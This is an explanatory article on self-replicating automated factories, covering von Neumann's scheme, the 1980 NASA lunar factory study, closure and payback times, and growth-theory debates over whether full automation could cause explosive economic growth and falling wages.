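# Self-replicating automated factories: how fast they could change the economy

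## What a self-replicating factory is and how copying compounds

A self-replicating factory is a set of machines and plants that together can make all, or nearly all, of what a copy of the set needs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-copying machine in the years after the Second World War. A 1980 summer study for NASA, the US space agency, sketched a factory that would land on the Moon and build more of itself from lunar soil. Researchers who expect artificial intelligence to run robots about as well as people use their own hands have since asked what would happen to an economy that could manufacture robot workers along with everything else.

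Factories already build other factories indirectly, since steelworks, machine shops and construction firms supply the equipment and buildings for new steelworks and machine shops. But they need workers, whom factories can't produce. Opinions differ sharply on whether markets would change within a few years or over generations if machines took over that work and ore, energy and land stayed cheap. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a 2026 essay, most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. The essay itself calculates that a fully automated economy would double in about a year.

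### Automated factories, robot factories and factories that copy themselves

Writers on the subject often confuse an automated factory, a factory that makes robots, and a set of plants that makes everything needed to build a copy of itself.

An automated factory runs with few workers or none. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, describes an IBM plant in Texas that assembled keyboards around the clock without anyone touching the product, though people still delivered the raw material by truck. Running such a plant produces more keyboards but does not increase the number of plants.

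A robot factory comes closer to copying itself. In 1981 the Japanese company Fanuc opened a plant in which robots made other robots almost without human help, and in a later Fanuc plant a two-armed robot assembles smaller ones. Freitas and Merkle call the robots there effectively self-replicating, since they can assemble robots like themselves "given parts". That condition is a major limitation, because someone has to supply the motors, bearings and chips, and the plant cannot expand if its suppliers cannot.

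A self-replicating factory makes its own parts and the machines that make those parts. No single machine in it has to copy itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on growth driven by robots, describes the replicator as an array of machines in many factories, each producing parts for machines that produce parts for other machines. Freitas and Merkle think that the factories of the United States, taken together, are already such a system, since something must have produced them. Critics object that this system includes a great many people. Freitas and Merkle answer that a system that produces all of its own structure is self-replicating whoever controls it. That is a reasonable definition, but the number of people matters for the economy because it determines how fast the system can grow. Nobody has yet built a system that can make nearly all of its own components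 and run almost without workers. Existing industry can do only the first, and the IBM plant could do only the second.

Forty years before Gershenson and Čejková (2021) wrote, in *Artificial life*, that factories where robots construct other robots "have never existed in the real world", Fanuc had opened one. Their wording is too loose, because the claim holds only for factories that build the robots from raw materials up.

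Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, express the distinction in equations. In Direct growth, human-run factories make robots at a rate that does not depend on how many robots exist. In the simplest form, dX/dt = q and the stock of robots, X, rises linearly. In Replicative growth, existing robots help make new ones, so dX/dt = rX and the stock rises exponentially. Their full equations multiply each rate by a feedback term that can speed up or slow down growth. They class today's humanoid robots under Direct growth.

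They also show that a robot population amplifies itself only if its members produce new robots faster than old ones wear out. Suppose a robot lasts ten years on average. If it contributes 0.2 new robots a year, it makes two in its lifetime, and the population grows by about 10 percent a year. If it contributes 0.05 a year, it still helps to build robots, but the population would shrink without human-run production.

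### Closure and the seed

Closure is the share of a factory's own parts, materials and energy that it can produce itself, measured by mass, number of parts or value. Without such a measure, trivial cases would count as replication. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of the 1980 study, gives the example of a robot that "reproduces" just by inserting a fuse into a second, otherwise finished robot. A self-replicating machine does not have to make its copy from nothing, which living things cannot do either, but it matters how much of the work was done outside the machine before copying starts.

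The list of things a factory must make may never end, because making a part takes tools, and the tools contain parts, some of which are new to the list. Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on the lunar design, explained when the list ends. If each part requires an average of one or more new kinds of part, the list grows without limit and closure is impossible. If the average is below one, the list eventually stops growing. At an average of 0.9, a factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part needs about 10,000 in total. This is why *Are self replicating machines feasible*, an engineering paper on the same problem, treats standard parts as essential.

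Suppose a factory weighs 100 tonnes and has 95 percent closure by mass. Outside suppliers must provide the other 5 percent of each copy, which engineers in this field call "vitamin parts". After ten doublings there are 1,024 factories with a total mass of 102,400 tonnes. Of the 102,300 tonnes added, about 5,100 came from outside, so each tonne of imports yields twenty tonnes of factory.

However, deliveries of outside parts have to double along with the factories. The first copy needs 5 tonnes of these parts, and the tenth doubling needs 2,560. Suppose the factories can double every year but the suppliers can send no more than 500 tonnes a year. The limit has no effect for the first seven years. The eighth doubling would take 640 tonnes, more than the suppliers can send, so from then on the stock grows by a constant 10,000 tonnes a year. After ten years it weighs 42,800 tonnes instead of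 102,400. Partial closure therefore allows exponential growth only as long as the industries outside the factory can also grow exponentially.

Measuring closure by mass also makes a factory look more self-sufficient than it is. Microchips weigh almost nothing, but Freitas and Merkle estimate that a machine for making them weighs several tons, perhaps 35,000 times as much as the few ounces of chips it contains. A factory that imports its chips can therefore have very high closure by mass and still depend on the chip industry for the parts that top most engineers' lists of vitamin parts. Its closure would be lower if measured by value.

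The last few percent of closure tend to be the hardest to achieve. Freitas and Zachary calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain the elements it is made of, using three guesses at its composition. Processing 2 to 14 tons of soil per ton of factory gave more than 90 percent closure. Full closure took 45 tons for the simplest composition, with 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 for the most varied, with 84. They concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 percent might well be cheaper. A factory also needs closure in energy and in information, meaning the control of its own operations, and it must make its parts fast enough as well as in sufficient number.

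The seed is the smallest set of equipment that can begin copying itself. The NASA team settled on 100 tons, partly because that was roughly the lunar payload of four Apollo missions, and chose one year as a trial copying time on similar grounds. Both figures are design assumptions. Freitas and Zachary said that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown. On Earth, the seed could be far larger than anything a rocket can lift, and its operators could buy whatever it lacked from ordinary firms. The seed's size matters less than one might expect, because starting with one ten times as large saves only a little over three doublings.

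### Doubling time and payback time

Doubling time is how long a stock or an output takes to double. At a steady growth rate g, it is about 0.69 divided by g, so an economy growing 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years.

Suppose self-replicating factories initially account for 0.1 percent of an economy's output and double every year, while the rest of the economy doesn't grow. The figures below set total starting output to 100.

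| Year | Self-replicating sector | Rest of the economy | Sector's share of output | Growth of total output over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 0.1% | – |
| 3 | 0.8 | 99.9 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 99.9 | 3% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 12.8 | 99.9 | 11% | 6% |
| 9 | 51.2 | 99.9 | 34% | 20% |
| 10 | 102.4 | 99.9 | 51% | 34% |

If the sector doubles every year, it becomes as large as the rest of the economy after about ten years, though for the first five it would barely register in national statistics. Letting the rest of the economy grow by 3 percent a year delays this by only about five months. The doubling time matters far more. If the sector doubles every two years, it takes twenty years to catch up. If it doubles every six years, as the world's stock of robots did most recently according to Forethought, it takes sixty.

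The example also assumes that the sector uses all of its output to expand. If it sold half, it would grow about half as fast and need about twenty years. For a time, using machines to make goods for sale slows the copying.

Payback time, the time a machine or sector needs to produce the value, material or energy that went into making it, limits how short a doubling time can be. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and delivers 10 megajoules a day, so its energy payback time is ten days. If an economy runs on such panels and spends all their energy on building new ones, the stock can grow by at most a tenth per day, or double about every seven days, however cheap everything else becomes.

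Doubling takes seven days rather than ten because new panels start contributing before the old ones have made back what went into building them. The effect can be large. Freitas and Zachary considered a 100-ton seed that makes its own mass in a year, after a year of setting up. If every factory builds its own copy alone, there are 512 factories after ten years, and they produce about 51,000 tons a year. If all the factories cooperate on each new one, so that it joins the work sooner, they produce about one million tons a year.

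An economy would probably take longer to double than a single machine takes to pay for itself. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour. The robot pays for itself in six weeks, but Binder estimates that the economy as a whole would take about a year to double, some nine times as long. Forethought calculates a payback time of five months for a $100,000 robot that does work worth $240,000 a year. However, the price of a robot today covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, and multiplying robots requires new factories. Those now take a year or two to build, and building them in weeks would be enormously expensive, if it were possible at all. After adjusting for this, and for cheaper AI labour, which shortens the time, Forethought arrives at about a year.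 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also derives a robot payback time of under six months, provided that construction time does not cause delays.

### What would count as fast

"Disruption" could refer to prices, jobs, total output or the market shares of existing firms, and these need not move together. In the table above, total output barely changes for five years, yet by then the self-replicating sector could be large enough to take over a particular market such as machine tools. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive early in the boom, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, and thinks factories might hire more people for a while.

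A technological discontinuity is a jump that puts a technology many years ahead of its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a collection of historical cases, measures the jump in years of progress at the previous rate. A single jump of 10 to 100 years is a moderate discontinuity, and one of 100 years or more is large. If the price of a good has been falling by 3 percent a year and suddenly halves, the jump is about 23 years of progress. For that good, a large discontinuity would need a price drop of roughly 95 percent. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten large, clear discontinuities from a search of 37 technological trends.

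Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth of world output above 30 percent a year, which means a doubling in under three years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses a stricter definition, under which world output must exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a crash does not qualify. The imaginary economy in the table passes the 30 percent mark only in its tenth year. Its output never jumps, because the sector follows the same smooth curve throughout, but the economy still ends up unrecognisable.

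Whether this could happen depends on three conditions. One is full automation, in which machines can do every task that production needs, including making and repairing machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* treats the economists' forecasts of slow growth as, in effect, forecasts that full automation will not happen. Binder adds that output could still grow a lot if a few tasks were left to people. For example, if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, provided the workers freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the remaining one.

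Another condition is high closure. Industry as a whole already has high closure, so on Earth the question is whether all the necessary industries, including chipmaking, can expand at a similar pace. The remaining condition is a short payback time. Fully automated plants with complete closure but a payback time of twenty years would double every fourteen to twenty years, not much faster than an economy growing at 3 percent does now.

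## What growth theory predicts when machines can replace labour

Rich countries have been adding machinery for two centuries, but none has come near the yearly doubling of the imaginary sector described above. Growth theorists usually explain this by a shortage of workers. In the standard model, which the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, output depends on capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), labour and technology, and each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before. A second excavator may help a crew of two a great deal, but a fifth would stand idle.

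If the owners of capital receive a third of income, roughly as they have in the United States since 1950, doubling the machines per worker raises output by only about 26 percent, while twice as many machines wear out. An economy that invests 25 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital each year can add to its capital until the stock is worth five years of output. After that, all investment goes to replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops unless technology improves. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) put the rise in what each worker can do at about 2 percent a year in developed countries since the Industrial Revolution.

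### Growth when output is proportional to capital

Machines that can do every job remove the shortage. Whoever buys a fifth excavator can also buy a robot to drive it, so the new machine is as useful as the first, and twice the capital (robots included) yields twice the output. Let v be the value of the capital stock in years of output, s the share of output that the economy saves and invests, and d the share of capital that wears out each year. Then

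growth rate = s / v − d

Trammell and Korinek write the same relation using the inverse of v, which they interpret as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

Full automation does not by itself make the growth rate high. With savings of 25 percent, a capital-to-output ratio of 3 and depreciation of 5 percent, growth is 8.3 minus 5, or about 3 percent a year, and output doubles in 21 years. That is close to the world economy's present growth rate, although it would continue without any new technology. With savings of 60 percent and a ratio of 1.5, growth is 40 minus 5, or 35 percent, and output doubles in two years. Raising savings alone would give 15 percent growth, and lowering the ratio alone would give about 12 percent.

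There is some reason to expect people to save more once machines can replace labour. Extra factories are of little use today because nobody would be free to staff them, and Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Trammell and Korinek are more cautious, because full automation would raise the return on investment, which could lead people to save more or less. It would also shift income towards owners of capital, who now save more than wage earners do, but the effect on saving would be different if most owners were retired people spending their wealth. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines keep improving, people with the preferences economists usually assume would not cut their saving fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. In that case the number of robots might double in the first year and triple in the second.

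The ratio of capital to output is harder to predict because it combines houses, power stations and machine tools. The von Neumann growth rate, which a later section estimates from national accounts, is instead calculated from the inputs each industry needs.

### What a robot may cost

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) was an early attempt to put such machines into a standard growth model. As *Explosive growth from AI automation* summarises the model, intelligent machines are at first so expensive that they do only the tasks at which they have the greatest advantage over people, but later they do most jobs. Output grows by 4.3 percent a year before the change and by about 40 percent after it, roughly as fast as computing capacity improves. The higher figure therefore depends on computers continuing to improve at that rate.

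Trammell and Korinek build on Hanson's work to show that robots can become worth using even if their price never falls. As ordinary equipment accumulates, wages rise, and eventually a robot costs less than the worker it could replace. From that point owners put part of their investment into robots, and output becomes proportional to capital. In their model this happens when equipment per worker exceeds a certain fraction of the price of a robot that does one worker's job. The fraction is one half if capital receives a third of income.

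*Explosive growth from AI automation* puts the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, which is about $424,000 of capital per worker. By this test, a robot that could fully replace a worker and lasted as long as other capital would already be worth building at about $850,000. The main obstacle would then be robots' limited abilities rather than their cost.

Fast growth requires a much lower price for artificial workers. The review calculates that output would grow by more than 30 percent a year if an artificial worker cost less than $150,000 multiplied by the savings rate raised to the power 10/7, assuming no technical progress and very little depreciation. It estimates that an AI system with the computing power of a human brain would cost about $15,000, so savings of 20 percent would be enough. But the review acknowledges that this estimate leaves out the robot's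 body, and the industrial robot systems it mentions cost around $100,000. The required savings rate rises to about 83 percent with a body at that price, or 43 percent with the $30,000 robot that Binder assumes. The review also considers a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, which would make the AI ten times as expensive and rule out explosive growth at the prices of the time. Computing has become a good deal cheaper since then.

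### The race between automation and investment

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study the transition to full automation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine would need to perform each one. As computing improves, machines can perform more of the tasks. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one is of little use without more of the others.

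In this model, automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the work that only people can do. It also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The net effect depends on how much capital there is. Labour stays scarce and well paid as long as each automated task has more capital than each remaining task has labour. That scarcity lasts until machines can do half of all tasks if there is as much capital as labour, or 91 percent if there is ten times as much capital. In one example with ten times as much capital, wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks and then fall by about 85 percent.

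Korinek and Suh simulate several futures. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages rise with it. If machines can do every task after twenty years, or after five, growth settles at 18 percent a year. The formula above gives the same figure, because at full automation their assumptions imply a savings rate of 56 percent, a capital-output ratio of 2 and depreciation of 10 percent. Wages collapse before automation is complete, after about three years in the faster case. In a fourth simulation, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks but a long tail remains. Wages collapse in that case too, but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up and labour is scarce again.

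Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead and assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation, and that the supply of computation grows without limit. For physical work, "computation" includes the energy the machines need. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work probably includes energy supply and infrastructure upkeep, while supplementary work probably includes hospitality and crafts. Machines end up doing all the bottleneck work because the number of people cannot grow as fast as the economy, but people may keep some supplementary work indefinitely.

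Before this change, computation and human skill each make the other more valuable. Afterwards, their contributions to output add together, and total output grows at the same rate as computation. Restrepo takes the growth rate of computation as given, so the model does not predict how fast an economy could build the computers, power stations and robots, which is the question that matters for self-replicating factories.

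### Wages and labour's share of income

In Restrepo's model, no worker can earn more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. If the computation needed to replace an electrician costs $20,000 a year, an electrician's pay cannot stay above $20,000. As the economy grows, labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero. Korinek and Suh reach the same result for full automation, and so do Trammell and Korinek in nearly all the cases they examine.

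Whether wages themselves fall is less clear. Restrepo argues that total wages would never drop below their level before AGI, because workers could always set up a zone without the new machines and produce as they did before. But Korinek and Suh's assumptions imply that wages end up almost two-thirds below their starting level. The two results are compatible because they start from different economies. Restrepo starts from an economy without computers, whereas Korinek and Suh start from one in which workers already have plenty of machinery. In their model, workers lose the extra pay that came from having tools and end up earning what they could produce with no machines.

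Trammell and Korinek explain that wages can fall because owners move capital from the tools people use into robots when robots become more productive. Wages then rise only if people's work with tools improves fast enough to compensate. If capital earns a third of the income from that work, the productivity of that work has to rise more than half as fast as that of robots.

Workers fare worse when land is scarce. Restrepo concedes that the argument about the separate zone fails if people and machines compete for resources whose supply is fixed. Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives a tenth of income to their slowest simulation, in which some tasks always remain for people. In that version, wages peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after about 25.

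Workers could also do better. Trammell and Korinek find that wages rise rapidly where robots are good but imperfect substitutes for people and land is plentiful, because abundant machines make the remaining differences between people and robots valuable. They compare robots to immigrants with different skills, whose arrival may hurt some natives but raises natives' total pay. Customers may also prefer a human carer, athlete or priest, and Korinek and Suh find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even if machines could do them. In growth theory, the prediction that labour's share of income would fall is fairly firm, but predictions about what a worker could buy are much less certain.

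### Automating research

Most of the discussion so far concerns machines that produce goods. People arguing about explosive growth often confuse these with machines that do research.

Research becomes harder as knowledge advances. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that, in the long run, technology improves only about a third as fast as the research workforce grows. If that workforce grows with the population at 1 percent a year, technology improves by about 0.33 percent a year. Automating only research, while people still produce the goods, would raise this to 0.5 percent. The gain is small because the computers used for research have to come from an economy that still depends on human labour.

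Growth could rise sharply for a time. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The combined computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doubling about every ten months. Research into software and chips has also yielded much higher returns than research in general, possibly high enough to sustain explosive progress in those fields. But some experiments have to be done in sequence, and some knowledge comes only from running real factories, which could slow progress. A firm may also invest less in a new process if it expects a better one to replace it within months.

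Growth speeds up far more when machines can do research as well as production. Each new machine adds to output, some of that output funds research, and research makes every machine better. In Trammell and Korinek's models, this usually makes the growth rate keep rising until some resource runs out. Korinek and Suh also find that growth can run away once machines can do enough of both kinds of work. Growth does not run away in Restrepo's model, because the supply of computation grows at a fixed rate. Research there raises growth by a fixed proportion. If research is as hard as the estimate above suggests, computation growing by 30 percent a year would make output grow by about 40 percent a year.

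Automated production matters more than research here, because copying existing machines can produce fast growth without any research. Research without automated production probably cannot sustain fast growth for long, unless it leads to machines that can take over production.

### Bottleneck tasks

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, an early survey of this debate, set out three arguments for explosive growth and nine against, and concluded that none of the nine decisively ruled it out. Since then, Korinek and Suh, and separately Restrepo, have worked out much more fully what happens to wages, and Binder has replaced the single stock of capital with industry accounts. The most important sceptical addition is an attempt to measure how much bottleneck tasks have held back growth in the past.

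A bottleneck task is one that nobody can automate or scale up, and that limits output however cheap everything else becomes. How tightly it limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. When the elasticity is below 1, an input that becomes cheaper takes up a smaller share of costs, and the scarce input takes up a larger share. At 0.5, for example, halving the price of machine work leads producers to use about 41 percent more of it relative to human work, so machines' share of spending falls. At exactly 1, the shares would not change.

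In an economy where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, suppose 5 percent of costs initially go to a task that nobody can expand, while machines do ever more of everything else. When automated work reaches X times its starting level, output reaches 1 / (0.95/X + 0.05) times its starting level.

| Automated work | Total output | Share of costs going to the fixed task |
|---|---|---|
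| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% |
| Unlimited | 20 | 100% |

If automated tasks start with 95 percent of costs and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, even infinitely productive machines can raise output no more than 20-fold. Increasing automated work from 10 to 1,000 times its starting level less than triples output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". In general, if automated tasks start with a share S of costs and the elasticity is σ, output can rise at most by a factor of 1/(1−S) raised to the power σ/(1−σ). Unlimited automation of cognitive work, to which they attribute a third of GDP, would add 50 percent to output at an elasticity of 0.5, and less than 20 percent at their preferred value of 0.3. These are one-off gains, and by this reasoning an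 economy that automated only office work would still need people to build, repair and carry things.

The same mechanism explains why a haircut or an hour of teaching has become more expensive relative to a television. The economist William Baumol called it cost disease. As manufacturing becomes more productive, services whose productivity does not rise have to raise pay to keep their staff, and they take up a growing share of spending. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies Baumol's idea to AI, which it treats as the latest step in two centuries of automation. It shows that growth can stay steady, with capital's share of income well below 100 percent, even when automation is nearly complete.

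Jones and Tonetti offer two kinds of evidence that the elasticity is low. First, computer chips have 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers and other information technology has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. Second, direct estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are mostly below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite values from 0.3 to 0.7 and argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower still. This evidence comes from economies in which machines could do only some of the work, so it cannot establish how production would change if robots could do nearly all of it.

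Jones and Tonetti also try to measure what automation has contributed. They estimate that in the US private business sector, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, the sector would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth (the part of growth that extra capital and labour do not explain). Growth came mostly from machines taking over more tasks, and much less from improvements in machines at tasks they already did. Self-replicating factories would therefore add little by copying today's machines if each copy still needed the same human work. The exact numbers are less certain. Jones and Tonetti asked a ChatGPT research tool to list which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, and when they halve the resulting rate of automation, the 3.6-point advantage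 of machines in private business falls to 0.1.

### Hammond's case against explosive growth

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Hammond accepts that AI could speed up growth considerably for a time but cannot see it staying at 30 percent. One of Hammond's objections is that growth can continue at a steady rate forever only if doubling capital exactly doubles output. If output rises by even slightly less, growth eventually fades, and if it rises by more, growth accelerates towards infinity. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, and Hammond thinks that forecasts of explosive growth follow trivially from assuming it.

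The objection is correct about the distant future but has little bearing on the first few decades. In the earlier example of an economy growing by 35 percent a year, if output rose only with the 0.95 power of capital, growth would still be about 31 percent after capital had grown tenfold and about 23 percent after it had grown a thousandfold. With a power of 0.8, however, those rates would fall to 20 and 5 percent, so a moderate departure from proportionality would slow growth considerably within a few doublings of capital.

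Trammell and Korinek consider the most likely source of such a departure, natural resources that receive about 5 percent of income. Without technical progress, growth would eventually stop. With technical progress, they find, full automation would still multiply the long-run growth rate more than tenfold. Progress of 1 percent a year would support growth of 20 percent instead of 1.5. Their result requires that the economy can keep substituting machines for land at the same rate. Whether it can depends on physical resources and cannot be determined from the models.

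Hammond also points out that research has been getting less productive. This weakens predictions that depend on AI making discoveries ever faster, but the growth formula assumes no discoveries. Another argument compares robots to guest workers in Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrants makes each additional worker worth little. But guest workers do not bring factories with them. If an economy can build the factories as well as the robots, an additional robot would lose value only if something else, such as land or customers, failed to expand.

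Increasing returns in one firm or city may not add up to increasing returns for a whole economy. A pizzeria that reinvests its profits can keep improving until people get tired of pizza, and new ideas about pizza do not help anyone make hamburgers. This counts against models in which growth accelerates because of scale. Steady growth of 35 percent requires only that a second set of factories produce as much as the first and that there be buyers or investors for the output, which is a question of prices and competition.

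Hammond's doubts about institutions are harder to answer, and growth models have no variable for how well institutions cope with rapid growth. China grew around 10 percent a year, but it started from a low base and used technology that already existed elsewhere. Courts, planning offices and property rights in a rich country might not cope with three times that pace.

### How much the bottlenecks would leave room for

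Proponents of explosive growth reply first that a 20-fold increase is enormous. Output would grow by 35 percent a year if the increase took ten years, 16 percent if it took twenty, and less than 4 percent if it took eighty. A limit on the final level of output therefore does not rule out explosive growth before output reaches it. The growth rate depends on how quickly machines take over the other 95 percent of tasks, and on how quickly factories can make enough machines to do them.

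A stronger reply, which underlies Binder's twentyfold example, is that workers freed from other tasks can move to the remaining ones. *Explosive growth from AI automation* calculates that if machines cannot do 10 percent of tasks, output could rise 100-fold at an elasticity of 0.5. The table below applies the same reasoning to the case where machines cannot do 5 percent of tasks. It assumes that all costs are initially wages, that all workers are equally able to do the remaining tasks, and that the machines' capacity is unlimited.

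| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum rise in output if nobody moves | If all workers move to the remaining task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 0.7 | about 1,100-fold | about 22,000-fold |

Binder's example corresponds to the top row, in which the economy cannot substitute at all. Published estimates of the elasticity span a narrow range, but the choice of value matters a lot. Changing it from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the limit on output by a factor of about 300.

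The assumption that anyone can do the remaining work is optimistic. Trammell and Korinek point out that a skill most people cannot acquire acts much like scarce land, so those who have it grow richer while the rest gain little. If the last task were repairing chipmaking equipment, most former drivers and cashiers could not do it. Assuming unlimited machine capacity is also optimistic. The review notes that if machines supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise no more than tenfold even with full automation. Early in the build-out, the number of robots might therefore limit growth more than the tasks that robots cannot do.

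It also matters where the bottleneck lies. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can build more machines without people, but people are still needed to make consumer goods. The stock of machines then grows by the formula above, regardless of what happens in the consumer sector. If capital has a one-third share in producing consumer goods, and the elasticity there is exactly 1, consumption grows a third as fast as the machines do, and workers keep two-thirds of the income from that sector. With an elasticity below 1, consumption would hardly speed up, even as the number of machines grew explosively. Binder similarly argues that cost disease would make human services expensive relative to manufactured goods, and that people may want other people to keep babysitting and singing, but that neither would stop physical production from expanding.

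Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to stay with people for decades include calming a patient with dementia through the night, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. None of these is needed to build a machine tool, though rewiring a renovated building, which is also on their list, comes closer. A self-replicating factory could grow quickly in an economy full of bottlenecks, provided that none of them was a task needed to make the next factory. If one was, and few people could do it, expansion would slow to the rate at which they could work.

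Economists and AI optimists agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap to how seriously each side takes weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it quite possible that automation will accelerate growth, but expects the large gains to wait until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. *Explosive growth from AI automation* also finds that automating tasks at a steady pace would produce slow growth first and extremely fast growth towards the end, because automating each of the last tasks removes a constraint on all the others. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Simulations by Jones and Tonetti range from growth of only 2.5 percent in 2075 to an explosion around 2060. Bayesian Investor's reply to their paper, *weak links and limits to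 economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because automation will come sooner than they assume.

Economic data do not yet support the early dates. Trammell and Korinek find that capital and labour still complement each other, that growth is not rising, and that the supply chains for robots and computers show little sign that machines making machines is driving an expansion. There is no evidence so far of a self-replicating sector, though one in its first years could be hidden in such data.

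## Self-copying machines that have been designed or built in laboratories

Growth models assume a machine that can build more machines. Engineers have been trying to design one since the 1940s, and they have built several devices that copy themselves in some narrow sense. How long copying takes depends on what the machine starts with. A robot that joins finished modules has copied itself in minutes, while a factory that starts from rock would need about a year on optimistic assumptions, and perhaps centuries if its design called for rare elements. A copying time therefore means little unless one also knows how much of itself the machine makes and what has to be supplied.

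### Von Neumann's scheme

Two objections once seemed to rule out self-copying machines. The first is that a machine must be more complicated than anything it makes. Freitas and Merkle report that von Neumann noticed that a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it stamps out, so complexity seems to drop at every step of manufacture. The second is that a machine needs a description of itself to copy itself. Because the description is part of the machine, it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

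Von Neumann's scheme for a self-copying machine has four components. A constructor builds any machine whose description it receives, provided it has the parts. A copier duplicates descriptions without interpreting them. A controller makes the constructor follow the description, makes the copier duplicate it, attaches the duplicate to the new machine and switches the machine on. The fourth component is the description, which covers the constructor, copier and controller but not itself.

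The machine avoids an endless regress of descriptions because it uses one description both as instructions to follow and as an object to copy. Living cells do much the same when they read DNA to make proteins and copy it before they divide. The copies need not be simpler than the original, since a longer description yields a more complicated machine. If the description also covers a loom, each round of copying produces a loom, so a factory could copy itself and still make goods to sell.

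Von Neumann described the physical version only informally. In the account by NASA's 1980 team, the machine moves about in a "sea" of spare parts, picks them up one at a time, checks each against its tape and throws back the wrong ones. Von Neumann based his proof on an abstract grid of squares, each in one of 29 states that depend on the square's own previous state and those of its four neighbours. A pattern in this grid can compute whatever a general-purpose computer can and build any pattern of the permitted kind, including itself. The proof shows that self-copying is logically possible, but it can't be used to estimate cost or speed, because the spare parts are free and already quite elaborate.

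### The lunar factory of 1980

The NASA summer study tried to include making the parts, starting from lunar soil. *Feasibility*, the engineering chapter of the report, describes two designs. In one, a complete factory builds three copies of itself and then switches to making goods, so three generations yield 40 factories. The other starts as the 100-ton seed and grows outwards.

After the seed lands, robots put up a temporary solar array, and five paving robots spend a year melting soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. The finished seed is a disc 120 metres across under a canopy of solar cells. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around it and carry the soil to chemical plants, which use hydrofluoric acid to separate out metals and silicon. Other machines cast metal and basalt into parts and finish them with lasers, and assembly robots build machines from the parts.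 The mining robots tip the waste back into the inner edge of the pit so that the disc has ground to expand onto.

The one-year copying time is based on rough estimates. The team estimated that a seed able to make 100 tons of its own components in a year would weigh 63 to 146 tons, which implies a copying time of roughly 8 to 18 months. It would need 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts of power. Chemical processing accounts for about three-quarters of the uncertainty in mass and nearly all of the uncertainty in power. The team could estimate the weight of a mining robot far more precisely than the amount of equipment needed to turn soil into pure materials.

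The copying time also depended on limiting which elements the factory would produce. An appendix, *LMF Chemical Processing Sector* (LMF stands for Lunar Manufacturing Facility), estimates that a factory able to produce all 84 elements in common industrial use would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself, because some of them are so rare in lunar soil. The team started instead with the few elements needed for structures, magnets and electronics. They added the chemicals required to extract those elements, then the substances required to make the chemicals, and repeated this until nothing new appeared. The final list had 18 elements, 12 minerals and 11 further chemicals. Because hydrofluoric acid attacks ordinary pipes and tanks, the factory would also have to make special steels or protective linings from what was on the list. The team showed that the factory could probably make some of everything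 it needed, but not that it could make enough, which would have required knowing the mass of every element in every structure and robot.

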